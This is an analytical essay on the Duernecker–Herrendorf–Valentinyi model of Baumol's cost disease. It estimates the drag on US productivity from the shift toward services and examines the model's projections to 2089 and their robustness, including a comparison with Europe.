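# The Duernecker–Herrendorf–Valentinyi model of services and the future of cost disease

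## Cost disease and how much it has slowed US growth

Cost disease is the fall in aggregate productivity growth that occurs when an economy shifts toward sectors whose productivity grows slowly. In rich countries, spending and workers have been moving for decades from farms and factories to services like health care, schools and restaurants. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2024) conclude that this movement between sectors, known as structural change, will continue to slow US productivity growth, but by less than it did in the past.

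The question matters for forecasts about AI. Some researchers think AI could cause explosive growth of roughly 30% a year, about ten times the pace of the past century. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count growth as explosive only if world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. One objection is that the sectors AI cannot speed up would come to dominate the economy and hold its growth down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this as the reason partial automation cannot sustain explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once automation has removed the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks that are hard to improve.

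### Baumol's argument

The idea goes back to William Baumol, whose *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) sorted economic activities by the role labour plays in them. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to reduce it.

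Baumol's model has two sectors. Output per hour is constant in the first and grows at a rate $r$ in the second:

$$Y_1 = aL_1, \qquad Y_2 = bL_2e^{rt}$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the amounts of labour, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Wages are the same in both sectors, because workers would otherwise leave the one that paid less. Wages rise at the same rate as productivity in the growing sector.

Suppose productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise by 2% a year. The cost of a manufactured item then stays the same. An orchestra has to match the pay rise but produces no more music, so the cost of a concert rises by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. In the model, the cost of the slow sector's output relative to the fast sector's is $(b/a)e^{rt}$, which grows without limit.

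What follows depends on the buyers. If they go on dividing their spending between the two sectors in fixed proportions, they buy less and less of the slow sector's output relative to the fast sector's, and the ratio falls toward zero. Baumol thought something like this had happened to hand-made pottery and to large stately houses. But buyers may instead want the two outputs in the same ratio whatever they cost, or a government may subsidise the slow sector to keep the ratio up. Then labour has to keep moving into the slow sector, and the growth rate of the whole economy is

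$$g = \frac{r}{1+Ke^{rt}}$$

where $K$ is the initial ratio of labour in the slow sector to labour in the fast one. With $r$ at 2% and labour evenly split at the start, growth begins at 1% a year. After fifty years it is 0.54%, with 73% of workers in the slow sector, and after a hundred years it is 0.24%, with 88% there.

People associate Baumol with the fear that sectors with almost no productivity growth will absorb nearly all workers and growth will nearly stop. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) call this the "apocalyptic" scenario in the manuscript of their article. Baumol derived it only for the case in which the ratio of the sectors' outputs stays constant, though he thought that demand for retailing and higher education would rise with income and that families would keep paying ever larger college fees. Coey (2025) illustrates how strong the assumption is with an example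 in which people want exactly one unit of computer code with every house, and programmers become steadily more productive while builders do not. Nearly all labour ends up building houses and growth goes to zero, because code cannot substitute for a house, however cheap it becomes.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers replace one product with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities they buy when the relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the products are substitutes, and the one whose relative price rises takes a smaller share of spending. If it is below 1, they are complements, and that product takes a larger share, because buyers cut back on it by proportionally less than its price has risen. Filippucci, Gal and Schief show in the supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI* that cost disease requires complements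 in a simple model where only prices drive spending. With substitutes, spending would shift toward the fast-growing sectors and aggregate growth would rise.

Spending shares also depend on income. Economists call a good or service a luxury if its share of spending rises as people grow richer, and a necessity if its share falls. A service with slow productivity growth can therefore take up a growing share of spending if it is a luxury, even when it has good substitutes.

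The American record fits neither of Baumol's two cases exactly. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, studied US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that the stagnant ones became more expensive relative to the rest and that their relative real output fell. Their share of nominal output still rose, because the fall in relative output was too small to offset the rise in relative prices.

### How sector shares enter aggregate growth

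A simple accounting rule connects sector shares to growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the capital and labour that go into it. Aggregate TFP growth is the average of the sectors' TFP growth rates, with each sector weighted by its value-added share, which is its part of total GDP at current prices:

$$\Delta \log A_t = \sum_n S_{nt}\,\Delta \log A_{nt}$$

Labour productivity, real value added per unit of labour, follows the same rule with one extra term:

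$$\Delta \log LP_t = \sum_n S_{nt}\,\Delta \log LP_{nt} + \sum_n \left(S_{nt} - S^{W}_{nt}\right)\Delta \log H_{nt}$$

$S^{W}_{nt}$ is the sector's share of all wages and $H_{nt}$ is its labour. A sector with 10% of value added but only 6% of the wage bill gets more value out of its labour than the average sector, so aggregate productivity rises when labour moves there. The first sum captures differences in productivity growth between sectors, and the second captures differences in productivity levels.

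Cost disease slows growth mainly by shifting the economy towards sectors with slower productivity growth, which a two-sector calculation can illustrate. Duernecker and colleagues report that from 1947 to 2019, labour productivity grew by 2.05% a year in goods (agriculture, mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities) and by 1.24% in services. Goods made up 45% of value added in 1947, so the weighted average was 0.45 × 2.05 + 0.55 × 1.24, or about 1.60%. By 2019 their share had fallen to 20%, which lowers the average to about 1.40%. Each sector's growth rate is held constant in this calculation, so the decline of 0.20 percentage points comes entirely from the change in weights.

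### The drag from 1949 to 2019

To measure the effect, Duernecker and colleagues used data on 63 industries from WORLD KLEMS, a database of output and inputs by industry, and extended the series to 2019 with the joint accounts of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and Bureau of Labor Statistics. They then calculated what growth would have been if each industry's productivity had grown as it did but its share of value added had stayed at its 1948–1952 average. The difference between this figure and actual growth is the reallocation drag.

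Labour in these figures means hours weighted by pay, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a porter's. Comparing raw hours would mean assuming that a worker who changes industry immediately has the average skill of the new one.

| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | Drag on TFP growth (points) | Labour productivity growth (% a year) | Drag on labour productivity growth (points) |
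|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.15 | −0.08 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 0.15 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.44 | −0.20 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.46 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 1949–2019 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.16 |

Over the seventy years, cost disease reduced annual growth by 0.24 percentage points for TFP and 0.16 for labour productivity. If the shares had stayed fixed, TFP would have been 18% higher in 2019 and labour productivity about 11% higher.

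Labour productivity suffered less for two reasons. First, many industries with slow productivity growth start from a high level of productivity, so moving labour into them adds to growth through the second term of the formula, though this gain fades as their slow growth erodes the advantage. Second, many of them also added capital per worker faster than average, which raises labour productivity but not TFP. In the 1970s structural change even increased labour productivity growth, which Duernecker and colleagues tentatively attribute to the oil shocks.

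They also describe structural change as a major contributor to the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s, but their figures support this only for the 1980s. Between the 1960s and the 1970s, TFP growth fell by 0.75 points. It would have fallen by 0.77 with frozen shares, so structural change explains none of that drop. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, TFP growth fell by 0.82 points and would have fallen by 0.54 with frozen shares, so structural change explains about a third of the drop.

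The drag on TFP growth peaked at 0.48 percentage points in 1979–1989 and has shrunk every decade since, to 0.13 in 2009–2019. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that slow sectors hold growth back more and more. The labour productivity figures are less reassuring. In percentage points, the drag on labour productivity growth was a third as large in 2009–2019 as in the 1990s, but growth had slowed so much that the drag still removed the same proportion, about a quarter, of the growth that fixed sector shares would have given.

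Nordhaus's estimates were larger, between 0.27 and 0.89 percentage points a year depending on the method. His study period ended in 2001, so it missed two decades in which the effect was fairly weak. He measured output per hour worked without adjusting for skill, so differences in workers' education between industries counted as differences in productivity. He also compared growth under the initial industry shares with growth under the final ones, whereas Duernecker and colleagues compare growth under the initial shares with actual growth. In the two-sector example, growth falls from 1.60 to 1.40, so Nordhaus's method gives a drag of 0.20. If the shift is steady, actual growth averages about 1.50, so the other method gives a drag of 0.10, half as much.

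Earlier drafts by the same three economists used other periods and definitions. *Unbalanced Growth Slowdown* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2016) put the drag at 0.37 points a year for the private economy alone. *Structural Change within the Service Sector and the Future of Baumol's Disease* (Valentinyi, Herrendorf and Duernecker, 2017) attributed about a third of the fall in productivity growth between 1947–1967 and 1996–2016 to structural change.

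These figures use frozen value-added shares as an accounting benchmark. They do not measure growth that the United States could have kept by preventing workers from changing jobs. Filippucci and colleagues explain that if workers cannot leave the fast-growing sector, it produces more and its price has to fall further for the output to sell. The sector's share of total value then shrinks by more than if the workers had left, and aggregate growth is lower.

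### Progressive and stagnant services

If goods disappeared from the two-sector example, growth would still be 1.24% a year. It could fall below that only through changes within services, which already make up four-fifths of the economy and whose industries differ enormously. Duernecker and colleagues therefore divide the 37 service industries into 20 "progressive" ones, where labour productivity grew faster than the services average over the postwar period, and 17 "stagnant" ones, where it grew more slowly. Productivity grew by 2.35% a year in progressive services, faster than in goods, and by 0.33% in stagnant services. An economy made up only of stagnant services would come close to the stagnation Baumol feared.

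Broadcasting and telecommunications (4.74% a year), air transport (4.50%) and wholesale trade (2.84%) are progressive. Education (0.65%), hospitals and nursing homes (0.11%) and restaurants and bars (−0.50%) are stagnant. More surprisingly, computer systems design (0.83%) is stagnant, while retail trade (2.12%) and the category covering performing arts, spectator sports and museums are progressive. Baumol used retail trade in 1967 as an example of a service with little room for lasting productivity gains.

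Measured productivity fell over seventy years in seven of the stagnant industries, including restaurants. Part of this may be a measurement problem. If expensive restaurants gradually replace cheap ones, both the number of staff per meal and the quality of the meal rise. Statisticians who count the extra staff but miss the extra quality will record a fall in productivity that didn't happen. Tighter regulation can also lower the figures, as can the adjustment for skill, because an industry that hires better-educated workers has to produce more to keep its measured productivity the same.

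The division between progressive and stagnant services is also not entirely stable. Duernecker and colleagues split the period at 1983 and classified every industry again in each half. Twenty-two industries stayed in the same group and 15 changed, 11 of them from progressive to stagnant and 4 the other way. Those 15 are mostly small and account for about 21% of services value added, so Duernecker and colleagues consider the grouping reasonably robust. That seems fair for a model that needs only the two group averages. But the fact that about two in five service industries changed group weakens Baumol's stronger claim that an activity's technology determines whether its productivity will grow quickly or slowly.

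## The model: why slow-growing services need not take over

To forecast how sector shares will change, Duernecker and colleagues need a model of how buyers respond to changing prices and incomes. Their model has three sectors, which produce goods, progressive services and stagnant services.

### Production and prices

Labour is the only input. Output in sector $i$ is

$$Y_i = A_iH_i, \qquad i = g, p, u$$

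where $H_i$ is labour adjusted for skill, $A_i$ is productivity, and $u$ (for "unprogressive") stands for stagnant services. The model does not explain why productivity grows faster in telecommunications than in hospitals. It takes each sector's growth from the data. There is no separate capital, so $A_i$ includes the effect of better equipment as well as better technology.

If all firms paid the same wage and had no other costs, a unit of labour would produce the same value in every sector. In the data it does not, so the model adds a wedge $\tau_i$, which works like a tax on wages that households get back as a lump sum. With the wedge for goods set to zero, relative prices are

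$$\frac{P_i}{P_g} = (1+\tau_i)\frac{A_g}{A_i}$$

As in Baumol's model, a sector becomes more expensive relative to goods if its productivity grows more slowly. From 1999 to 2019 the wedge averaged 0.17 for progressive services and 0.46 for stagnant ones, so a unit of labour in stagnant services produced 46% more value than one in goods.

Households are identical and supply a given amount of labour. There is no investment or foreign trade, so GDP equals consumption and household preferences determine how spending responds to prices and income. Duernecker and colleagues defend this simplification for the United States, where trade is a small part of the economy and the sector shares of consumption and investment have followed similar long-run trends. Leaving out investment could still make the model too pessimistic about growth. In many older models, manufacturing produces all investment goods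 and therefore never disappears. Duernecker and colleagues answer that investment is also shifting towards services, and that services take over in the long run whether or not the model includes investment.

Households in the model buy value added rather than finished products, so a restaurant meal counts as part farming, part trucking and part restaurant service. This approach works only if the links between industries stay fairly stable.

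### How households divide their spending

Households first divide their spending between goods and services, and then divide the services part between progressive and stagnant services. The two levels allow two different elasticities of substitution: $\sigma_c$ between goods and services, and $\sigma_s$ between the two kinds of services. At the first level, utility is

$$C = \left(\alpha_g^{\frac{1}{\sigma_c}} C^{\frac{\varepsilon_g-1}{\sigma_c}} C_g^{\frac{\sigma_c-1}{\sigma_c}} + \alpha_s^{\frac{1}{\sigma_c}} C^{\frac{\varepsilon_s-1}{\sigma_c}} C_s^{\frac{\sigma_c-1}{\sigma_c}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_c-1}}$$

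Here $C_g$ and $C_s$ are the quantities of goods and services, and the $\alpha$s are constant weights. The utility index $C$ appears on both sides because the importance of each category depends on how well off the household is. The $\varepsilon$s control this dependence. If they all equal 1, rich and poor households facing the same prices divide their spending in the same proportions. The second level has the same form, with $\sigma_s$, $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_u$ in place of the first-level parameters.

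A household that minimises its costs will spend on stagnant and progressive services in the ratio

$$\frac{P_uC_u}{P_pC_p} = \frac{\alpha_u}{\alpha_p}\left(\frac{P_u}{P_p}\right)^{1-\sigma_s}C^{\,\varepsilon_u-\varepsilon_p}$$

The ratio of spending on stagnant services to spending on progressive ones is a constant times a price effect times an income effect. If stagnant services double in relative price, the price effect halves the ratio when $\sigma_s$ is 2, leaves it unchanged when $\sigma_s$ is 1, and raises it by 41% when $\sigma_s$ is 0.5. The income effect raises the ratio as households grow richer if $\varepsilon_u$ is larger than $\varepsilon_p$, which means that stagnant services are luxuries relative to progressive ones.

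The equation for services and goods is

$$\frac{P_sC_s}{P_gC_g} = \frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha_g}\left(\frac{P_s}{P_g}\right)^{1-\sigma_c}C^{\,\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_g}$$

Duernecker and colleagues assume that goods and services are complements ($\sigma_c<1$) and that services are the luxury ($\varepsilon_s>\varepsilon_g$). Under these assumptions, spending shifts towards services as incomes rise and as services become more expensive relative to goods, which has been the trend. If this continues, services eventually make up the whole economy, and long-run growth depends on which services people buy.

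$C$ and GDP generally grow at different rates when there are income effects. Duernecker and colleagues therefore solve the model with $C$, then calculate GDP from the resulting outputs as WORLD KLEMS does.

The income effects in these equations never fade. Many older models instead assume that people need a minimum amount of, say, food. As incomes rise, this minimum becomes negligible and spending shares stop responding to income. Duernecker and colleagues build on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which uses preferences whose income effects persist. In the 2020 manuscript of that article, Comin and colleagues split data on OECD countries at the median income. They could not reject the hypothesis that spending on services relative to manufacturing responds equally strongly to income in both halves. Duernecker and colleagues similarly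 find that, within American services, the ratio of stagnant to progressive services still rises with aggregate productivity after they remove the effect of prices.

### Proposition 2

Persistent income effects seem to favour Baumol's pessimistic scenario, because people who keep getting richer keep shifting their spending towards stagnant services. Proposition 2 of the article shows that this shift has a limit. It assumes that goods have already shrunk to nothing, that the wedges are zero, and that productivity grows at constant rates $a_p$ in progressive services and $a_u$ in stagnant ones. The ratio of stagnant to progressive spending then grows at the rate

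$$-(\sigma_s-1)(a_p-a_u) + (\varepsilon_u-\varepsilon_p)\,g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of $C$. The first term is the price effect and the second is the income effect.

Suppose stagnant services have no productivity growth and already make up nearly the whole economy. Income then barely grows, and the income effect almost disappears. But progressive services still become cheaper every year relative to stagnant ones. If the two are substitutes, buyers move towards progressive services and the stagnant share falls. An economy made up almost entirely of zero-growth services therefore cannot last, because demand for those services depends on income growth that they do not generate.

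More generally, there is a threshold growth rate $a_u^*$ between zero and $a_p$:

- If stagnant services grow more slowly than the threshold, progressive services take over and the economy's growth rate approaches $a_p$.
- If stagnant services grow faster than the threshold, they take over and the economy's growth rate approaches $a_u$.
- At exactly the threshold, the shares stay constant.

Long-run growth can never be lower than the threshold. Oddly, a small fall in stagnant-sector growth could even raise it, by tipping the economy towards progressive services. Rearranging an equation in the proof gives

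$$a_u^* = a_p\cdot\frac{\dfrac{\sigma_s-\varepsilon_u}{\sigma_s-1}+\dfrac{\varepsilon_s-1}{1-\sigma_c}}{\dfrac{\sigma_s-\varepsilon_p}{\sigma_s-1}+\dfrac{\varepsilon_s-1}{1-\sigma_c}}$$

The model crucially assumes that $\sigma_s$ is above 1. If it were below 1, the price effect would also favour stagnant services, and they would take over no matter how slowly they grew. The result also requires progressive services to keep improving forever.

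Duernecker and colleagues stress that a positive threshold exists however strong the taste for stagnant services. This is true as long as more consumption always raises utility, which they ensure by requiring, among other things, that $\sigma_s$ be larger than $\varepsilon_u$. But a stronger taste for stagnant services lowers the threshold, which can come very close to zero. The proposition therefore rules out an economy dominated by services with no growth at all. Whether it also rules out one that grows at 0.1% a year depends on the parameters.

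Comin and colleagues use a single elasticity of substitution for all categories and regard complements as the empirically relevant case. In that case, if all sectors have the same income elasticity and capital intensity, the sector with the slowest technological progress determines long-run growth, as Baumol feared. A faster-growing sector can keep a lasting share of spending only if demand for it rises enough with income to offset its falling price.

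Duernecker and colleagues write that Comin and colleagues assume sectors are complements, but the 2020 manuscript states its long-run result for substitutes too. If all sectors are equally capital-intensive, its formula for substitutes also implies a threshold. The two articles therefore differ less in their mathematics than in what they find about substitution. Comin and colleagues find that agriculture, manufacturing and services as a whole are complements, which is compatible with substitutes within services. A related eleven-sector model in *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe* (Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez, 2021) also provides evidence against using a single elasticity, because it fitted the data much worse when all sectors had to share one.

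### Evidence that the two kinds of services are substitutes

The first piece of evidence is a change in the American data around 1970. Until then, stagnant services became more expensive relative to progressive ones, and spending on them rose relative to spending on progressive ones. After 1970 the relative price rose faster, but the spending ratio levelled off. Duernecker and colleagues compare this with the four possible combinations of preferences:

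| The two services are | Stagnant services are | Spending ratio before 1970 | Spending ratio after 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Luxuries | Rises if the income effect is stronger | Can level off as the price effect grows |
| Substitutes | Necessities | Falls | Falls |
| Complements | Luxuries | Rises | Rises faster |
| Complements | Necessities | Rises if the price effect is stronger | Rises faster |

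The observed pattern is possible only if the two kinds of services are substitutes and stagnant services are luxuries. The comparison assumes that $C$ grew about equally fast in both periods, but productivity growth slowed after 1970. Even so, complements would not fit the pattern. Slower income growth would weaken the income effect, but the faster rise in relative prices would still have pushed the spending ratio up. A bigger problem is that the argument relies on one turning point in one country. If something else held back spending on stagnant services after 1970, such as a change in public spending on health or education, its effect would wrongly appear in the model as an effect of prices.

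The second piece of evidence is household data from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1999–2015, which interviews each household for up to four consecutive quarters. Duernecker and colleagues kept urban households that had completed all four interviews and whose head was between 25 and 65, and dropped the top and bottom 5% by income and by spending. This left 87,017 observations. They used input-output tables to convert each household's purchases into value added by sector.

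A simple comparison of spending and prices could mislead, because households misreport what they spend and strong local demand can raise local prices, making it look as if high prices caused high spending. Duernecker and colleagues therefore used instruments, which are variables that predict spending or prices but should not share these problems. They used the household's after-tax income and income quintile as instruments for spending. For prices, they used prices in other regions, which follow the national trend but should not reflect local demand.

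They first estimated how spending responds to income. A household with 1% more income spent 0.74–0.78% more on goods, 1.01–1.07% more on progressive services and 1.06–1.18% more on stagnant services. These estimates support the assumption that stagnant services are luxuries relative to progressive ones, though the gap is small in most specifications. Progressive services are necessities only relative to stagnant ones, since spending on them rises slightly faster than income.

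They then estimated the model's equations twice, once controlling only for household characteristics and once also controlling for region, year and quarter. Separately, they calibrated the model to the whole economy by choosing the parameters that best reproduced the two spending ratios in every year from 1947 to 2019.

| Parameter | Calibration to the US economy | Household estimate, basic controls | Household estimate, added controls |
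|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_c$ (goods and services) | 0.269 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| $\sigma_s$ (progressive and stagnant services) | 1.029 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| $\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_g$ | 0.193 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| $\varepsilon_u-\varepsilon_p$ | 0.101 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Every effect has the same direction in all three columns. Goods and services are complements, the two kinds of services are substitutes, and both income effects are positive. The calibrated model follows aggregate productivity and employment shares closely, but this is weak evidence for the preferences because Duernecker and colleagues take sector productivity and the wedges directly from the data. A model that matches the spending ratios will therefore match employment shares almost automatically.

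### How much depends on an elasticity of 1.029

The calibrated $\sigma_s$ is barely above 1. If stagnant services doubled in price relative to progressive ones, the spending ratio would fall by only 2%, compared with 15% or 30% under the household estimates. The calibrated income effect is also weak, since doubling $C$ would raise the ratio by just 7%.

Duernecker and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also calibrated a Cobb–Douglas version, with $\sigma_s$ equal to 1 and no income effect within services, and it matched the data almost as well. In that version, households always divide their services spending in the same proportions. The aggregate data are therefore hardly enough to distinguish weak substitutes from services whose spending shares don't respond to prices at all. An earlier calibration by Valentinyi and colleagues, with data to 2016, gave a $\sigma_s$ of 1.03, which is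 nearly the same, so the low value is not due to the last few years of data.

Duernecker and colleagues prefer the version with substitutes because of the household estimates. Both household estimates of $\sigma_s$ are more than five standard errors above 1, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06. They are reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size. Duernecker and colleagues warn that the household and economy-wide parameters need not be equal, because preferences of this kind do not generally add up across households with different incomes. Households also pay directly for only part of the hospital care, schooling and government services that count in GDP, and these are among the largest stagnant services.

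The threshold in Proposition 2 is sensitive to the parameter values. The data do not determine $\varepsilon_g$ and $\varepsilon_p$ separately, and Duernecker and colleagues give 0.91 for both as an example of values that work. With those values and the calibrated parameters, the threshold is about 18% of the growth rate of progressive services, or 0.42% a year if they keep growing at their postwar rate of 2.35%. Stagnant services grew at 0.33%, which is below the threshold, so progressive services would eventually take over. But if $\sigma_s$ were 1.02 rather than 1.029, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would be 0.25% and stagnant services would take over.

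The household estimates give a much higher threshold, between 0.70% and 0.95%, so stagnant services at their postwar growth rate would clearly lose out. (Duernecker and colleagues set $\varepsilon_g$ and $\varepsilon_p$ to 1 in that estimation. This makes $\varepsilon_u$ larger than $\sigma_s$, contrary to their requirement, but the numerator of the formula is still positive, which is enough for the result.)

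Uncertainty about $\sigma_s$ matters less for the next few decades than for the very long run. Even if $\sigma_s$ were exactly 1 and there were no income effect, stagnant services would keep a constant share of services spending rather than take over. The exact value of $\sigma_s$ becomes important if the productivity gap between the two groups grows far beyond its past size, as it might with AI.

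Other evidence on substitution is mixed. Duernecker and colleagues point out that Margarida Duarte and Diego Restuccia, comparing countries in 2005, also found two groups of services to be substitutes, though they grouped the services differently. When Duernecker and colleagues split services into six categories, each with its own elasticity parameter, all the calibrated parameters lay between 0 and 1. Because the elasticity between two categories depends on several parameters, this does not mean that every pair of services is complementary, but it does not confirm the main model's finding either. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez reproduced the American result with their more detailed model, but for most European countries the same model implies that the share of stagnant services will keep growing.

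## The projection to 2089 and how well it holds up

To estimate future cost disease, Duernecker and colleagues run their calibrated model from 2019 to 2089, a period roughly as long as the one over which they measured the past drag. They assume that productivity in each of the three sectors grows at a constant rate equal to its average over some past period. Labour also grows at its past average rate, and the wedges stay at their past averages. The model then determines how households divide their spending each year as prices and incomes change, and how fast aggregate productivity grows.

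The projection depends on which past period it is based on, so Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi try four. They also test Baumol's pessimistic scenario by using the averages for 1999–2019 but setting productivity growth in stagnant services to zero. The figures below are from the June 2022 manuscript, in % a year.

| Past period used | Goods (assumed) | Progressive services (assumed) | Stagnant services (assumed) | Whole economy, 2019–2039 | Whole economy, 2069–2089 |
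|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2019 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1989–2019 | 1.76 | 1.91 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1999–2019 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1999–2019, zero growth in stagnant services | 1.52 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Growth slows in every case, but by no more than 0.10 percentage points. With zero growth in stagnant services, it slows by 0.08 points. The manuscript's text gives 0.2 points for this case, but its table contradicts that figure. Assuming zero growth is a mild test because stagnant services grew by only 0.17% a year in 1999–2019.

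All these growth rates are far below the 1.53% a year that the United States averaged from 1947 to 2019, mainly because the assumed sector rates are low. Progressive services, for example, grew by 2.35% a year over the whole postwar period but by only 1.05% after 2007. Average growth over the seventy years ranges from 0.46% to 0.95% depending on which past period the sector rates come from, a much larger difference than reallocation makes in any of the simulations. The exercise therefore isolates the effect of changing sector shares rather than forecasting growth, and it leaves out any technology, such as AI, that might change the sector rates.

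### Why so little drag remains

Most of the past drag came from the decline of goods, whose share of value added fell by 25 points. In the simulation, that share falls by only another 9 points, to 11% in 2089. Stagnant services make up 60% of services value added in 2089, barely more than the 59% they made up in 1947.

At the 1999–2019 rates, a services sector that is 60% stagnant grows by 0.4 × 1.50 + 0.6 × 0.17, or about 0.70% a year, while goods grow by 1.52%. Moving 9% of the economy from goods to services therefore lowers growth by 0.09 × 0.82, or about 0.07 points, which matches the fall in the table. If goods later disappeared, growth would fall by only another 0.09 points.

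The mix of services is stable because the price effect and the income effect almost cancel at the calibrated parameters. When Duernecker and colleagues extend the simulation to the year 3019, employment in goods shrinks towards zero, but neither kind of service comes to dominate even after several hundred years.

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi do not test how the projection changes when only the elasticity between the two kinds of services changes. A rough calculation suggests that it matters only moderately by 2089. If the elasticity were 0.5, the two kinds of services would be clear complements. With the same income effect and the 1999–2019 rates, stagnant services would then reach about 71% of services instead of 60%. Growth in 2089 would be about 0.6% a year instead of 0.74%, which is noticeably lower but still far from stagnation.

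### Is the future drag really smaller than the past one?

Duernecker and colleagues conclude that cost disease will slow growth less in the future than it did in the past, because they project a future slowdown of at most 0.10 percentage points, compared with a past drag of 0.16 points. But the two figures measure different things. The past figure is how far growth fell short, on average, of what it would have been with fixed sector shares, while the future figure is the fall in growth between the first and last twenty years of the simulation.

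Their table allows a rough estimate of the future gap. With the 1979–2019 averages, growth is 0.99% in the first two decades, when the shares are still close to those of 2019, and 0.94% over the full seventy years. The difference of 0.05 points is about a third of the past drag. The other three choices of past period give differences between 0.01 and 0.04 points. Duernecker and colleagues do not report this estimate, and it probably overstates the drag. Because of the wedges, productivity gets a small boost whenever labour moves to services. The 0.99% includes this boost, but frozen-share growth as they define it for the past does not. The sector shares and wedges in the manuscript imply a boost of about 0.04 points a year, and removing it would bring the future gap close to zero.

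The past effect can also be measured as a change between two periods. The drag from reallocation on labour productivity growth averaged about 0.04 points in 1949–1969 and 0.20 points in 1999–2019, an increase of 0.16 points. The future equivalent is 0.10 points or less. The conclusion holds on both measures, though by a much smaller margin on this one.

Even with a smaller future drag, the economy does not recover the growth it has already lost. Measured productivity grew by 1.14% a year in 1979–2019, but the simulation that uses the average sector growth rates of those years gives only 0.94% a year for 2019–2089. In the 1980s and 1990s, goods were a larger part of the economy than they are now, and labour was moving into services faster, which gave growth a larger boost. Most of the slowdown therefore happened before the simulation starts.

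### Three robustness tests

The wedges have very little effect on projected growth. Duernecker and colleagues tried every combination of the wedges' highest and lowest values from 1999–2019, and projected growth in 2069–2089 stayed between 0.73% and 0.75%.

The next test allows for quality improvements that statisticians miss, which make prices appear to rise faster than they do. Duernecker and colleagues replaced the measured price growth of stagnant services with a weighted average of that rate and the slower rate for progressive services, then recalibrated and reran the model. With equal weights, growth starts at 1.08% and ends at 1.03%, a fall of 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.07. They conclude that their main simulation gives an upper bound on the drag. This holds if the missed improvements are mostly in stagnant services. If statisticians miss just as much in progressive services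 such as telecommunications or retail, the true gap in price growth between the two groups is no smaller than the measured one.

The least reassuring test splits services into six industry groups instead of two: trade (including hotels and restaurants), transport, business services, finance and real estate, government services (including education and health), and everything else. Growth then falls from 0.87% to 0.73%, twice the fall in the main simulation. Duernecker and colleagues emphasise that growth ends up almost where it did in the main simulation, and that the fall of 0.14 points is still smaller than the past effect of 0.16. But the past and future effects are nearly equal if both are measured as a fall between the first and last twenty years. The average gap is more reassuring, at about 0.07 points (0.87 minus 0.80). Duernecker and colleagues do not explain why growth starts higher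 with six groups, so it is hard to say which version to trust.

### Europe

A finer division of services makes a larger difference in Europe. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez used their model with nine service sectors to project productivity per hour worked for 2017–2027, assuming that each sector kept growing at its average rate for 1997–2017. In the United States, projected growth slows only from 1.55% to 1.49% a year. In the EU14 (the pre-2004 members of the European Union except the United Kingdom), it slows from 1.44% to 1.08%. That slowdown is nearly as large as the effect they find for structural change since the 1970s.

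They give two reasons for the difference. First, services productivity in the EU14 grows by only 0.6% a year, compared with 2.4% in both agriculture and industry, so each further shift towards services lowers aggregate productivity growth more than it does in the United States. Second, the mix of services shifts towards those with weaker productivity growth. In Germany, for example, business services' share of value added rises by 6 percentage points over the decade even though their productivity falls by 1.1% a year, while the share of retail and wholesale trade falls even though its productivity rises by 2.4% a year. If services are modelled as a single sector, which leaves out these shifts, the projected slowdown for the EU14 is half as large.

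The EU14 average probably overstates the slowdown for most Europeans. Only Ireland and Sweden grew faster than the EU14 figure of 1.44% in 1997–2017, so it cannot be an ordinary average of the countries, whether or not they are weighted by size. The projected falls for France, Germany, Italy and Spain are between 0.15 and 0.22 percentage points. These falls are still significant where growth is already low. Italy's growth would halve, from 0.30% to 0.15%.

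The projections also depend on which past years they are based on. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez repeated them using reference periods of every length from the last 5 years to the last 20. The EU14 slowdown averaged 0.21 points but ranged from 0.03 to 0.42, while the American slowdown averaged 0.05. They also note that Ali Sen, using a model with only two service sectors, found that the drag would fade in Europe too, and they suspect that the coarser division explains the disagreement. In *Deindustrialization, Structural Change and the European Productivity Dilemma* (2024), a later summary of research on the subject, Duernecker still expected European growth to decline further as stagnant sectors expanded.

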